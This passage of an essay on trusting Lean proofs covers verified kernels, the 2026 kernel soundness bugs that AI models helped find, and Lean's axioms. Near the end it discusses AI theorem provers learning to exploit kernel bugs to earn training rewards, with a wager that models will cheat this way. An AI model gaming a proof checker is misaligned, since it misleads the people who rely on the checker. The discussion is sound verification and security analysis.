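Bresolin and Mamino therefore prove a closer connection. Lean's logic proves a sentence about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers if and only if ZFC with Carneiro's list of axioms proves it. A mathematician who thinks that those axioms are true, and not merely consistent, can then accept a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. This requires the direction from Lean to set theory, which Bresolin and Mamino have proved only on paper, relying on Carneiro's model. They have formalized the direction from set theory to Lean in Lean itself.

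### What changed in Lean 4

Carneiro's thesis is about the logic of Lean 3. Carneiro explains in *Lean4Lean* (2026) that his soundness proof does not apply directly to Lean 4, mostly because of two new features of the kernel.

An inductive type is nested if it refers to itself inside another type, such as a tree in which every node has a list of subtrees. Lean 3 translated nested types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel, so the consistency proof only had to cover the simpler ones. Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel for speed, so the consistency proof now also has to cover the rules that the kernel generates for nested types.

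The other is eta for structures, by which a pair p equals (p.1, p.2), the pair of its components. In Lean 3 this was a theorem, which a proof had to cite. Lean 4's kernel treats the two as interchangeable whenever it compares types, so it accepts more terms. Carneiro believes this causes no soundness problem, and it does seem harmless, since a pair in set theory is determined by its components. But someone still has to extend the soundness proof to cover it. Sebastian Ullrich's 2023 doctoral thesis deals with some of the changes.

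The 2019 thesis also contains a mistake. Carneiro had claimed to prove unique typing, which says that any two types of the same term are equal under the rules of computation. The proof sorted typing derivations into levels. It required that substituting a term of level j into a term of level i give a result whose level is at most the larger of the two, but the result is only guaranteed to have level at most i + j. Carneiro now lists unique typing as a conjecture. He reports that the consistency result survives because other routes to the model avoid unique typing. Still, an expert on Lean's logic made this mistake in a careful proof, which is a good reason to have the consistency proof checked by machine too, as Carneiro plans to do.

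### Proving that a program follows the rules

A consistent logic doesn't help if the kernel departs from it. A verified checker is a checker with a machine-checked proof of a theorem of roughly this form:

if the program accepts t as a proof of S in environment E, then E ⊢ t : S.

Stating the theorem requires a mathematical definition of E ⊢ t : S that is separate from the program. The theorem is only about acceptance, so a program that rejected everything would satisfy it. This restriction is reasonable because wrongly accepting a proof is much worse than wrongly rejecting one. No checker for Lean could accept every valid proof and reject every invalid one, because type checking in Lean's logic is undecidable.

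Nipkow and Roßkopf (2021), in *Isabelle's Metalogic*, wrote and verified such a checker for the proof terms that Isabelle can produce when asked. Their main theorem is

check-proof Θ P p ⟶ Θ, set (hyps P) ⊩ p

Here Θ is a theory (the declared types and constants plus the axioms), P is a proof term, p is the claimed proposition, and hyps P lists the assumptions that P leaves open. If the checker accepts P as a proof of p, p follows from Θ and those assumptions by Isabelle's rules. The definition of the rules takes about 300 lines of a 10,000-line development. In Isabelle's own kernel, the abstract type of theorems alone takes about 2,500 lines.

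The theorem doesn't cover another 150 lines of unverified, handwritten code that pass Isabelle's data to the checker. It applies to one proof at a time and treats earlier theorems as axioms, so the unverified code must ensure that no theorem depends on itself. Definitions also count as axioms. The theorem only relates the program to the rules, so it doesn't show that Θ is consistent. The checker is also slow. It checked all 55,000 lines of set theory in the Isabelle distribution in 25 minutes, but took 26 minutes for 10,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL, about 12% of the main library.

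For Lean, Carneiro built a fast checker first and left most of the proofs for later. Lean4Lean is a complete reimplementation of Lean 4's kernel, written in Lean. It checks Mathlib and the libraries beneath it in about 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official kernel, which is in C++. Carneiro has verified the main body of the type checker, which consists of functions that call one another. For a fixed environment, and well-typed inputs where a function expects them, he has proved that

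- if `inferType e` returns A, then Γ ⊢ e : A,
- if `isDefEq s t` returns true, then Γ ⊢ s ≡ t, and
- if `whnf e` returns e′, then Γ ⊢ e ≡ e′.

Γ is the list of current assumptions, and ≡ is equality under the rules of computation. The function `whnf` evaluates a term just far enough to expose its outermost form.

The largest gap is that the result holds only for a fixed environment. Carneiro has not yet verified the function that adds declarations to the environment, and a kernel is useless without it. He also has not verified how the kernel handles inductive types, which include ℕ, or projections such as p.1. The proofs also rely on unique typing and related conjectures.

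One further assumption is false as stated. Lean stores a 20-bit number with every expression to record how far its unbound variables reach. The proofs assume that this number is always correct, but some expressions need a number too large for 20 bits. Anything can be proved from a false assumption, so the current theorem is not, strictly speaking, established. The program crashes before it can build such an expression, so the flaw is probably in the assumption's wording and not in the checker, but fixing it will take more work.

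Kernel verification is further along for higher-order logic. Harrison's verification of HOL Light left out the mechanisms for introducing definitions. Kumar, Arthan, Myreen and Owens added them and produced a kernel verified down to machine code, according to Nipkow and Roßkopf. Candle, a verified implementation of HOL Light, continues this work. These soundness theorems cover the logic as well as the program, because they show that what the kernel accepts is true in a set-theoretic model. Gödel's limit is why they need the explicit hypothesis that a large enough universe of sets exists.

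The same limit applies to MetaRocq, a type checker for Rocq that its developers verified in Rocq. They assume normalization, which means that evaluating a well-typed term always ends. They need this to prove that the checker halts, because it evaluates terms to compare types. But normalization implies consistency, because evaluating a proof of False would eventually give a proof in finished form, and False has none. So Rocq cannot prove normalization for its entire logic unless Rocq is inconsistent. Carneiro adds that MetaRocq also takes Rocq's guard checker as an axiom. The guard checker decides which recursive definitions are safe, and it has been a source of soundness bugs. However, MetaRocq also has a proof of completeness, which means that it accepts everything it should within the part of Rocq it covers. It can't yet check Rocq's standard library, because it lacks some features that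 the library uses.

Carneiro couldn't assume normalization for Lean, because it is false there. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand constructed a well-typed term whose evaluation never ends, and their construction works in Lean. Lean4Lean stops after 1,000 nested calls, which is enough for all of Mathlib. Endless evaluation doesn't make Lean inconsistent, because the 2019 consistency proof doesn't depend on evaluation ending.

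### Who checks the checker's proof?

Isabelle's kernel checked the proof that Nipkow and Roßkopf's checker is correct, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs about Lean4Lean. A faulty kernel could have accepted a faulty correctness proof. One could verify these kernels too, but then some other program would have to check the new proofs, and so on. Nipkow and Roßkopf call it "inevitable" that one has to trust some theorem prover to start with.

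A system that verifies its own checker keeps the original kernel in its trusted base, so it only partly fits the usual reply that each step replaces a large object of trust with a smaller or more independent one. But people now rely on the kernel for much less. Instead of needing Isabelle's kernel to handle every future proof correctly, they need it to have handled one 10,000-line development correctly. They also need the 300-line definition and the unverified connecting code to be right. A kernel bug that lets a bad proof through does no harm if the checker then rejects that proof. The bug could have compromised the checker only if the checker's correctness proof also triggered it, and that proof is fixed, so other people can study and recheck it.

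The reply is stronger when the proof about a prover is checked in a different one. Kumar and his colleagues proved their results about HOL Light's logic in HOL4, a separate program, so a HOL Light bug can't have affected the proof. Nipkow and Roßkopf suggest moving their own proofs to the verified HOL prover, though its code generator produces a different dialect of the programming language ML from the one Isabelle needs.

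Verification can also find bugs even if it doesn't settle the regress. Carneiro discovered a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel while trying to prove a lemma about Lean4Lean, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Anyone can confirm a bug found this way by running the resulting counterexample, without having to trust the prover.

The reply does not work for the logic, because each step up leads to a theory with stronger assumptions, which leaves more to doubt. Carneiro's theorem is a reason to trust Lean's logic about as much as set theory with inaccessible cardinals, but not more. That is still valuable, because set theorists have worked with such assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction.

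### From source code to a running machine

Even a correct proof about a kernel's source code doesn't cover the steps between that code and the processor. For example, Lean's logic defines natural numbers by counting up from zero, but the kernel uses compiled code for arithmetic on large numbers. Before Lean4Lean relies on fast addition, it confirms that the definition of addition in the environment satisfies a + 0 = a and a + (n + 1) = (a + n) + 1. This check ensures that the definition is addition, but it can't detect an error in the compiled code.

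Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described an attack through the compiler in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose someone alters a compiler's source code so that the compiler inserts a secret password whenever it compiles the login program, and inserts both alterations whenever it compiles a compiler. They compile the altered source once, then restore the original. The altered compiler will still insert both changes into any compiler it builds from the clean source, so reading the source code will not reveal them. The same attack would work on a proof assistant. A compiler could recognize the kernel code that compares types and alter it to accept one chosen false theorem.

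Candle's machine code is itself verified, so trusting Candle does not require trusting the compiler that produced it. But a compiler also produced the proof assistant that checked Candle's proof. An easier defense is to check the same proof with programs built by different compilers, since an attacker would have to corrupt all of those compilers in compatible ways. Lean has an independent checker, nanoda, written in Rust. Lean4Lean offers less protection against this attack because it runs on Lean's C and C++ runtime and shares its representation of expressions with the official kernel.

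## Kernel errors found in 2026 and what independent checkers caught

If the case for the de Bruijn criterion is right, a kernel will contain few errors and a second checker will catch most of them. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug (an error that lets a kernel accept a proof of False) in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Lean 4's kernel added arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections, mostly for speed, and he notes that these additions introduced some soundness bugs. In 2026 people started using AI models to look for more.

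In March, Stérin had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of False. It found seven in Rocq, none in the official Lean kernel, two in nanoda and one in Lean4Lean. These counts can't be used to rank the four checkers, because the model had unequal expert hints for them. The zero for official Lean is also weak evidence that its kernel was sound, because the search missed an error that became known in July. VulnCheck's security advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version before 4.32.2 as vulnerable, so the error was already there in March.

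### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture, unproved for nearly a century, says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted it, but it was wrong, as *Why is it all in the kernel?* explains on Paulson's blog, Machine Logic.

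Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it in Lean 4.32.2 the same day. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, wrote a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The error was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. When a tree type contains a list of subtrees, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type that it generates. A tree can also use a type `Labelled A k` instead of a list. Each value of this type contains an A, and k is a label that appears in the type's name but in none of its constructors. De Moura calls such a parameter a phantom. The kernel dropped k when it generated the auxiliary type and checked only what was left, so an expression that breaks the typing rules could be put in place of k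 without being checked. Kumar's proof used such an expression to derive False, and then the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

nanoda did check that position, but it had a different error. Lean stores a projection such as p.1 together with the name of the structure it belongs to. nanoda didn't compare this name with the type of the value. It would therefore accept a projection meant for one structure and applied to another, a bit like asking for the month of a temperature. Kumar's proof had a bad expression of just this kind in the place that the official kernel ignored.

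Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda error, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. The AI-assisted proof exploited both errors. According to the postmortem that skybrian quotes, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the errors were found together because models had become strong enough to find them.

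Carneiro had ported Lean4Lean's treatment of inductive types from the official kernel, so it had the same error. His correctness proofs couldn't reveal the problem, since they don't yet cover inductive types.

De Moura describes the bug as an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's logic. A declaration typed in the ordinary way can't trigger it, because Lean's front end checks the label. Triggering it requires a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean and can hand a declaration directly to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that the bad proof also got through comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs.

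### More routes to False

The mathematician Terence Tao called this period the "summer of Lean soundness bugs", according to DeMillo and Lipton's *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). A few days before the Collatz case, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel error with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was less serious because an attacker needed a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026).

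The August release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), list twelve changes made in response to kernel problems. Five fix definite soundness issues, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and the rest are mostly precautions. Two of the five errors also affected users of comparator. One was the unchecked label, and the other was a failure to recognize that certain universe expressions might evaluate to Prop, the type of all propositions.

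Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found with the company's internal models. Users first got the fixes in a patch release on 21 August. The Lean Language Reference describes them in *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) and again in September in *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

One of the three errors was in a cache. The kernel constantly has to check whether two terms are equal under the rules of computation. Its test never accepts unequal terms, but it sometimes fails to confirm that equal terms are equal. The test is therefore not transitive, since it can confirm a = b and b = c but fail to confirm a = c. To save time, the kernel grouped terms it had found equal and treated all terms in a group as equal. After comparing a with b and b with c, it would therefore accept a = c, which it would have rejected if it had checked that pair first.

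This extra "yes" is correct under Lean's written rules, in which equality is transitive, but it was dangerous for the kernel to give different answers at different times. For each inductive type, the kernel generates a recursor, which is the type's principle of induction and recursion, along with rules for computing with it. A carefully built input made the kernel generate a recursor whose type and computation rule disagreed, which yielded a proof of False. The new cache stores only the pairs that the kernel has actually compared. An OpenAI agent wrote two exploits for the bug, and nanoda catches both.

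Another error allowed data to be extracted from proofs, which the kernel is supposed to prevent because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. For example, the numbers 3 and 4 can each be used to prove that some number is greater than 2. If Lean let people extract the number from the proof, equal proofs would give equal numbers, and 3 would equal 4. To apply this rule, the kernel must check whether a term is a proposition, which it did by evaluating the term's type and looking for Prop. With some malformed terms, the evaluation gets stuck before reaching an answer. The kernel should have rejected these terms, but it treated them as non-propositions and allowed the extraction.

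nanoda accepted the resulting proof as well, because it had the same error. The developers believe that Lean4Lean does not. They also had to fix a second copy of the faulty check elsewhere in the kernel, next to a comment pointing out that the code there ought to call the shared function.

The last of Selsam's errors was in Lean's runtime, the compiled code that manages memory while a Lean program runs. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory when none remain. It uses a 32-bit counter, which wraps around after a few billion references. An attacker with at least 18 GB of free memory could overflow the counter, make the kernel use memory that the runtime had already freed, and use the resulting corruption to prove False. Lean now freezes an object whose counter overflows. This error couldn't affect nanoda, because it doesn't use this runtime.

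Other bugs were in code below the kernel. Gopinathan had already found a buffer overflow in the runtime in April while testing a verified compression program. He describes it in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* on his blog, kirancodes. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Trail of Bits exploited a low-level function for slicing strings, not the kernel. Lean's kernel also uses the GMP library for large numbers, and versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean's results wrong in corner cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had used version 6.1.2. According to the Lean Language Reference, a kernel that doesn't depend on GMP would catch these errors.

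### The Lean Kernel Arena

A public website, the Lean Kernel Arena, runs many Lean checkers on the same collection of files, which includes valid developments that a checker should accept and invalid ones that it should reject. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* reports that the official kernel of Lean 4.35.0 accepted all 97 valid files and rejected all 150 invalid ones. The valid files range from single definitions to all of Mathlib, which took 33.7 minutes and 9.9 GB of memory to check.

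Another 30 files have no expected answer. Several have names that refer to transitivity. In one group of three, the official kernel accepts the files labelled "left" and "right" but rejects the one that seems to combine them. This looks like the non-transitive test from the cache bug. That test is still there, and the developers have only stopped the cache from hiding it.

The Lean Kernel Arena also turns old exploits into tests. Its page for the Collatz bug, *Test "nested-unused-param"*, lists 19 entries, of which 15 reject the bad file. One crashes and one declines to answer. The two that accept it are an old official kernel, version 4.28.0, and an entry called "parse-only", which presumably does no checking. Lean4Lean now rejects the file too.

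For the cache bug, the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows 12 of 18 entries rejecting the bad file. Official version 4.28.0 and parse-only accept it, as do two lesser-known checkers, rpylean and nyaya. The results alone are not enough to tell whether those two checkers share the official kernel's error or have errors of their own. Either way, a second check with one of them would not have caught the bad file.

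A long list of checkers also overstates how many are independent. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental variant of nanoda that skips some comparisons for speed. It began as a copy of nanoda's code, so it probably inherited any errors in the parts its author left unchanged. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* explains that the site doesn't distinguish nanoda's rejections from its other failures, so a crash also counts as a rejection. This is harmless for someone deciding whether to accept a proof, but nanoda may be credited with finding errors it didn't find.

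The Arena makes it hard for a known error to go unnoticed in a checker that people use, but it can't do much about errors that nobody has found yet.

### Do two checkers multiply assurance?

Suppose that each of two checkers, A and B, wrongly accepts one in every thousand bad proofs. It is tempting to multiply and conclude that only one bad proof in a million gets past both. But the correct formula is

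P(A and B accept) = P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given that A accepts).

If the errors are independent, the last factor is 1/1,000 and the answer is one in a million. Suppose instead that a tenth of the bad proofs A accepts get through because of an error that B shares. These make up one in 10,000 of all bad proofs, and B accepts them all. The pair then lets through at least one bad proof in 10,000, a hundred times the rate for independent errors. A third checker with the same error wouldn't improve this figure.

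DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 attack on machine-checked proofs, blame nanoda's failure in the Collatz case on "shared architectural blind spots". They are wrong about that case, since the two errors were unrelated and nanoda checked what the official kernel had skipped. Their description does fit the faulty test for propositions, which nanoda shared.

The multiplication also fails for the Collatz proof, but for a different reason. The figures above are for bad proofs that arise at random, for example from a bug in a tactic, and such a proof would hardly ever trigger two unrelated errors at once. Kumar's proof contained a trigger for each error, so both checkers were certain to accept it. The last factor in the formula was therefore 1, even though the checkers had no error in common.

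A proof of this kind can fool both checkers only if both have a usable error at the same time. Suppose that each has one on 10% of days, independently of the other, and that an attacker knows about all of them and can combine them in one proof. The attacker can then fool both checkers on 1% of days, and could fool three such checkers on 0.1% of days. Adding checkers still helps, but the probabilities being multiplied are much larger than for a random proof, because a program is far more likely to have an error somewhere than a random proof is to run into it. If Breitner is right that stronger models brought both errors to light, then the discoveries weren't independent, and even 1% is too low.

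The four errors described above affected the two best-known alternative checkers as follows:

| Error in official Lean | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked label in a nested type | no, but an outdated version accepted the Collatz proof through another error | yes |
| Cache that depended on the order of comparisons | no | rejects the Arena's test file |
| Faulty test for propositions | yes | believed not |
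| Reference-count overflow | no | runs on the same runtime |

Either checker alone would have missed at least one of the four errors, but no error appears to be common to all three programs. That is fairly good evidence for using several checkers. However, four errors are a small sample, and people found them by attacking the official kernel, so this table wouldn't include errors that only nanoda has.

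### More kernels or smaller ones

De Moura concludes that independent checking still works. The Collatz proof got through only because two implementations had distinct errors, so users who rely on a second checker need current versions of both checkers. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's developers have promised to invest in more hardening, testing and independent kernels.

Paulson asks instead why Lean needs so much in its kernel. The HOL systems build inductive types and recursive functions outside the kernel, where a mistake can't lead to a proof of False. He observes that only the systems with stored proof objects seem to need everything in the kernel. Isabelle runs a lot of complicated software that nobody has to trust. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, for example, mentions six proof engines working at the same time.

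The 2026 errors support Paulson surprisingly well. Carneiro had named three features that Lean 4 added to its kernel, and all three were involved in errors. The Collatz bug was in nested inductive types, the faulty test for propositions let people misuse projections, and the GMP problem was in arithmetic on large numbers. A complicated kernel also weakens the case for a second checker, because its developers are tempted to port the difficult parts instead of writing them afresh. Lean4Lean acquired the Collatz bug through such a port.

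One reply is that Lean and Rocq users want definitions that compute, and without an evaluator in the kernel their proofs would be much longer. The size of the kernel also made no difference to the reference-count overflow. An LCF kernel also depends on its programming language's runtime, so a similar bug there could defeat it. Machine Logic acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. When that happens, Isabelle users normally have no stored proof to give to another checker.

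Lean 3's clean record is also weaker evidence for small kernels than it seems, because nobody attacked its kernel with the models of 2026, and the number of bugs people report depends on how hard they look.

The two proposals are compatible, since a simpler kernel is easier to reimplement. One compromise would be to construct nested types outside the kernel and keep inside it only the code that checks the result. Lean 4.34.0 makes a smaller change. Its kernel now type-checks the recursors it generates, which it previously accepted without checking. This makes the kernel longer but should make it safer, so line count would be a misleading measure of the change.

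### Ordinary proofs and hostile ones

These errors don't make ordinary Lean proofs likely to be wrong. All three of Selsam's errors need deliberately constructed input, and the Lean Language Reference concludes that they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for developments that only process their own code. VulnCheck rates the Collatz bug as medium severity and notes that the victim must run the attacker's metaprogram, for example by building a project or importing a malicious package.

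Mathlib's proofs still pass Lean 4.35.0, which has all of these fixes, so none of them depended on the errors. DeMillo and Lipton warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which an undetected flaw in a shared library spreads to everything built on it. That could happen, but developers can recheck a library after every fix, which takes about half an hour for Mathlib. Rechecking can't reveal a proof that depends on an unknown error, but a mathematician is very unlikely to add such a proof by accident, because ordinary mistakes rarely look like the elaborate inputs described above.

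Proofs written by AI models are harder to classify. A model may exploit the kernel without intending to deceive anyone if its training rewards every proof the kernel accepts. If a training run submits ten million bad proofs and one in a million gets through, about ten will earn a reward, and the model will learn to produce more like them. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a wager on whether models will cheat this way. Max, who has about eight years of experience with formal methods, is betting that they will, because companies have strong reasons to train models on theorem proving and reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Max adds that this may already have happened, since it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its soundness bugs by looking for them.

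## Axioms: what a proof assumes without proof

A kernel with no bugs at all would still accept some formulas without proof. These formulas are the axioms. For a theorem, the kernel computes the type of a proof term t and compares it with the statement S. An axiom declaration contains no t, so the kernel only checks that S is a well-formed formula, and then adds to the environment a name that counts as a proof of it. According to Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the reference manual, there are "no further requirements". The chapter has an example of what this permits:

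```
axiom false_is_true : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := false_is_true.elim
```

The kernel accepts the first line because `False` is a well-formed formula. The second line uses the rule that everything follows from `False`. In the notation E ⊢ t : S, its derivation is correct and the fault is in E.

The kernel could reject this particular formula, but not every axiom that contradicts the rest of the environment. An axiom S does so exactly when "not S" is provable, and no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it is provable.

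### Lean's three standard axioms

Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three axioms:

```
propext          : (a ↔ b) → a = b
Quot.sound       : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α
```

Under the axiom `propext`, short for propositional extensionality, two propositions that imply each other are equal, so a proof can replace one with the other anywhere in a larger formula.

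Given a type and a relation r on it, Lean can form a new type called a quotient, where `Quot.mk r a` is the element that comes from a. The axiom `Quot.sound` makes `Quot.mk r a` and `Quot.mk r b` equal whenever r relates a to b. For example, if we build fractions from pairs of numbers and let r relate (1, 2) to (2, 4), then 1/2 equals 2/4. The research project Lean Forward lists the real numbers among the types that people build as quotients.

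`Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one element and returns an element. A tutorial on Lean's website remarks that it "magically produces “data” from a proposition". The element it returns doesn't depend on what is inside the proof, so choice doesn't break the rule against extracting data from a proof, which one of the 2026 kernel errors violated. Given any proof that some number is greater than 2, it returns the same unspecified number greater than 2, so equal proofs still give equal results. However, nobody can compute which number it is.

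The three axioms together imply the law of excluded middle, that every proposition P is either true or false. The argument is due to Diaconescu:

1. Let U contain each x in {0, 1} for which x = 0 or P holds, and let V contain each x for which x = 1 or P holds.
2. U contains 0 and V contains 1, so neither is empty. Choice therefore picks an element u of U and an element v of V.
3. By the definitions of U and V, either P holds, or u = 0 and v = 1.
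4. If P holds, U and V both contain 0 and 1, so they are the same set. Choice picks the same element from the same set, so u = v.
5. If u = 0 and v = 1, then u and v differ, so by step 4 P does not hold.

Step 4 needs `propext` to turn the equivalent conditions for U and V into equal ones. It also needs the fact that two functions with the same values are equal, which Lean derives from `Quot.sound`. A proof that uses excluded middle therefore usually depends on all three axioms.

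Carneiro's consistency proof for Lean's logic covers these axioms, and mathematicians outside Lean routinely use the same principles. Some proofs need fewer of them. Among the small examples Colboubrani (2025) collected, 1 + 1 = 2 needs no axioms, and other theorems need only `propext`, only `Quot.sound`, or all three.

### How axioms travel through imports

Because the kernel doesn't recheck the earlier theorems that a proof cites, an axiom deep inside an imported library can support a theorem without appearing anywhere near it. Lean's command `#print axioms` finds such axioms. In effect, it

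1. collects every name that occurs in the theorem's statement and proof term,
2. looks up each name in the environment and collects the names in its type and in its definition or proof,
3. repeats this until there are no new names,
4. prints the names that belong to axioms.

According to Coq's *Vernacular commands*, Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command lists axioms, as well as parameters and variables, which a user can also declare without defining. If it finds nothing, it prints "Closed under the global context". Rocq normally prevents later computations from accessing the contents of finished proofs. The command's code has to bypass this restriction, according to Rocq's *Module Assumptions*.

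A theorem depends only on the axioms that its proof uses, directly or indirectly. If a library declares the axiom `false_is_true` but the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem never uses it, the theorem is unaffected. A later version of the library might start using it, so Lean's manual recommends storing the expected list of axioms beside the theorem with the command `#guard_msgs`, which produces an error when the list changes.

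### What the listing reveals

For most theorems in Mathlib, the listing contains only some or all of the three standard axioms. The Lean Language Reference describes the other entries that can appear.

The entry `sorryAx` means that the theorem or something it depends on has a gap. The axiom behind `sorry` provides an element of any type, including a proof of any proposition, so a theorem that depends on it has no proof yet. Gaps like this can survive in published work. Fichte and Szeider (2026) report in *count-catcher* that a checker with a correctness proof in Lean depended on two unproved lemmas. They have since removed the dependency.

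Any other unfamiliar name is a custom axiom or records a native evaluation. Custom axioms are often results established outside Lean. Fichte and Szeider mention a formalization concerning empty hexagons in sets of points, which relies on the fact that a very large logical formula has no solution. A verified program outside Lean confirmed this for a file containing the formula, and the formalizers recorded the result as an axiom. A reader has to trust that program and also trust that the file contains the same formula as the one in Lean.

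The listing contains only the names of axioms, and an axiom called `rosser_schoenfeld` could assert that 2 = 5. The reader has to print its statement and decide whether it is true. A listing with no suspicious axioms also doesn't show whether the definitions are right. The short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with a redefined `^`, for example, needs none.

### Axiom or hypothesis

People can also assume a theorem by making it a hypothesis. Take F and G from the Fermat example, where F is Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, G is the traditional version and `bridge` proves F → G. Someone who has `bridge` but no proof of F can write either of these:

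```
axiom wiles : F
theorem fermat : G := bridge wiles

theorem fermat_if (wiles : F) : G := bridge wiles
```

The proofs of `fermat` and `fermat_if` look the same, but their statements differ. `fermat` states G, so it looks exactly like a complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, and only the axiom listing shows that it assumes what Wiles proved. `fermat_if` states F → G and adds nothing to the listing. Readers can see its assumption in the statement, and therefore how little the theorem achieves.

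A hypothesis is easier to remove later than an axiom. Anyone who proves F can apply `fermat_if` to the proof and get G. Removing an axiom means editing the file that declares it and rebuilding everything that uses it. Mian and Siddique (2026), in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*, used hypotheses in this way. A number is powerful if the square of each of its prime factors also divides it, as with 8 and 9, and the conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. Their first theorem for numbers up to 10¹² has a hypothesis, `hall`, that 320 separate calculations all give the answer "true". That theorem's file compiles in seconds. Another file contains the calculations, which take about 16 hours of processor time, and uses them to prove the theorem without the hypothesis.

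A false hypothesis does less damage than a false axiom. The theorem "if 1 = 2, then 3 = 4" is correct and needs no axioms, but nobody can apply it, because nobody can prove that 1 = 2. If 1 = 2 were an axiom, every later proof could use it. However, a theorem with an impossible hypothesis is still worthless, and its axiom listing will not show the problem.

### Inconsistent axioms and false ones

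An axiom can be harmless in one logic and inconsistent in another. Lean's manual takes an example from programming languages. Suppose f is a function that works for lists of every type and returns a list of the same type, such as the function that reverses a list. In some languages f cannot inspect the type of the elements, so it makes no difference whether one first changes each element with a function g and then applies f, or does it in the other order. This principle is true in those languages, but adding it to Lean as an axiom yields a contradiction:

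1. Excluded middle says that a type either is ℕ or is not, so one can define f to return the empty list if the elements are natural numbers and to leave every other list alone.
2. Take a list with one element, of a type that has only that element, and let g send it to 42.
3. Applying g first gives [42], which is a list of natural numbers, so f then returns the empty list [ ].
4. Applying f first changes nothing, and g then gives [42].
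5. By the axiom, [ ] = [42], which is false.

An axiom can also be false without ever leading to a contradiction. Suppose the developer of a heating controller wants to prove that it never overheats a room, and writes

```
axiom sensor       : ℕ → ℕ
axiom sensor_bound : ∀ t, sensor t ≤ 100
```

Here `sensor t` represents the reading at time t. These axioms are consistent, since a function that always returns 0 would satisfy them. But if the real sensor sometimes reports 130, the second axiom is false of that sensor, and the safety theorem may be false too. This error won't lead to a proof of False, because nothing else in Lean constrains `sensor`. False statements about numbers can also be consistent, as in Bresolin and Mamino's example of set theory with the added axiom that set theory is inconsistent.

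A proof of False from a set of axioms shows that they cannot all be true, but years without finding one are only weak evidence that they are. For example, defining `sensor` as the function that always returns 0 and then proving the bound shows that the axioms are consistent, but does not show that the actual device obeys the bound.

### Native evaluation

Some proofs require a long calculation. In Lean, one can write a program that tests a statement, prove that its answer is correct, and have the kernel evaluate it to `true`. This adds nothing to the trusted base, but the kernel is slow. Mian and Siddique found that a single calculation covering numbers up to 10⁸ took 12.6 seconds, while one up to 10⁹ needed more memory than they could practically use. They split the work into 3,524 smaller calculations, which took about 46 hours of processor time. Their theorem for numbers up to 10¹⁴ depends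 only on the three standard axioms, and an automatic test rejects any change that would add another. Other people's unverified programs had already searched up to 10²².

Native evaluation is much faster. Lean compiles the program, runs it, and accepts the result as an axiom. Fichte and Szeider used it to count the 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids where each of eight symbols appears exactly once in every row and column. The calculation checks 7.9 terabytes of data, far more than the kernel can process.

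The kernel evaluates a function by following its definition, whereas native evaluation runs machine code. The compiler usually produces this code from the definition, but Lean's developers have replaced some functions with handwritten code for speed, using the attributes `implemented_by` and `extern`. If the two versions of a function f disagree on some input x, the kernel can prove f(x) = a while native evaluation adds the axiom f(x) = b for a different b, and False follows. With native evaluation, the trusted base therefore also includes the compiler, the runtime and every handwritten replacement that the calculation uses.

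Compiled code and the kernel do sometimes disagree. Irving (2025) posted a four-line example in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*. It converts 2⁶⁴ to a 64-bit number, which wraps around to 0, then subtracts 1, which wraps around to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. The kernel proves that the result has this value, but the compiled code gave 1. Lean's developers had a fix within hours. cmlsharp (2025) reported another mismatch that December. In the same thread, Eric Wieser commented that `native_decide`, the tactic for native evaluation, is "well-known to have soundness bugs", though he still encouraged people to report them.

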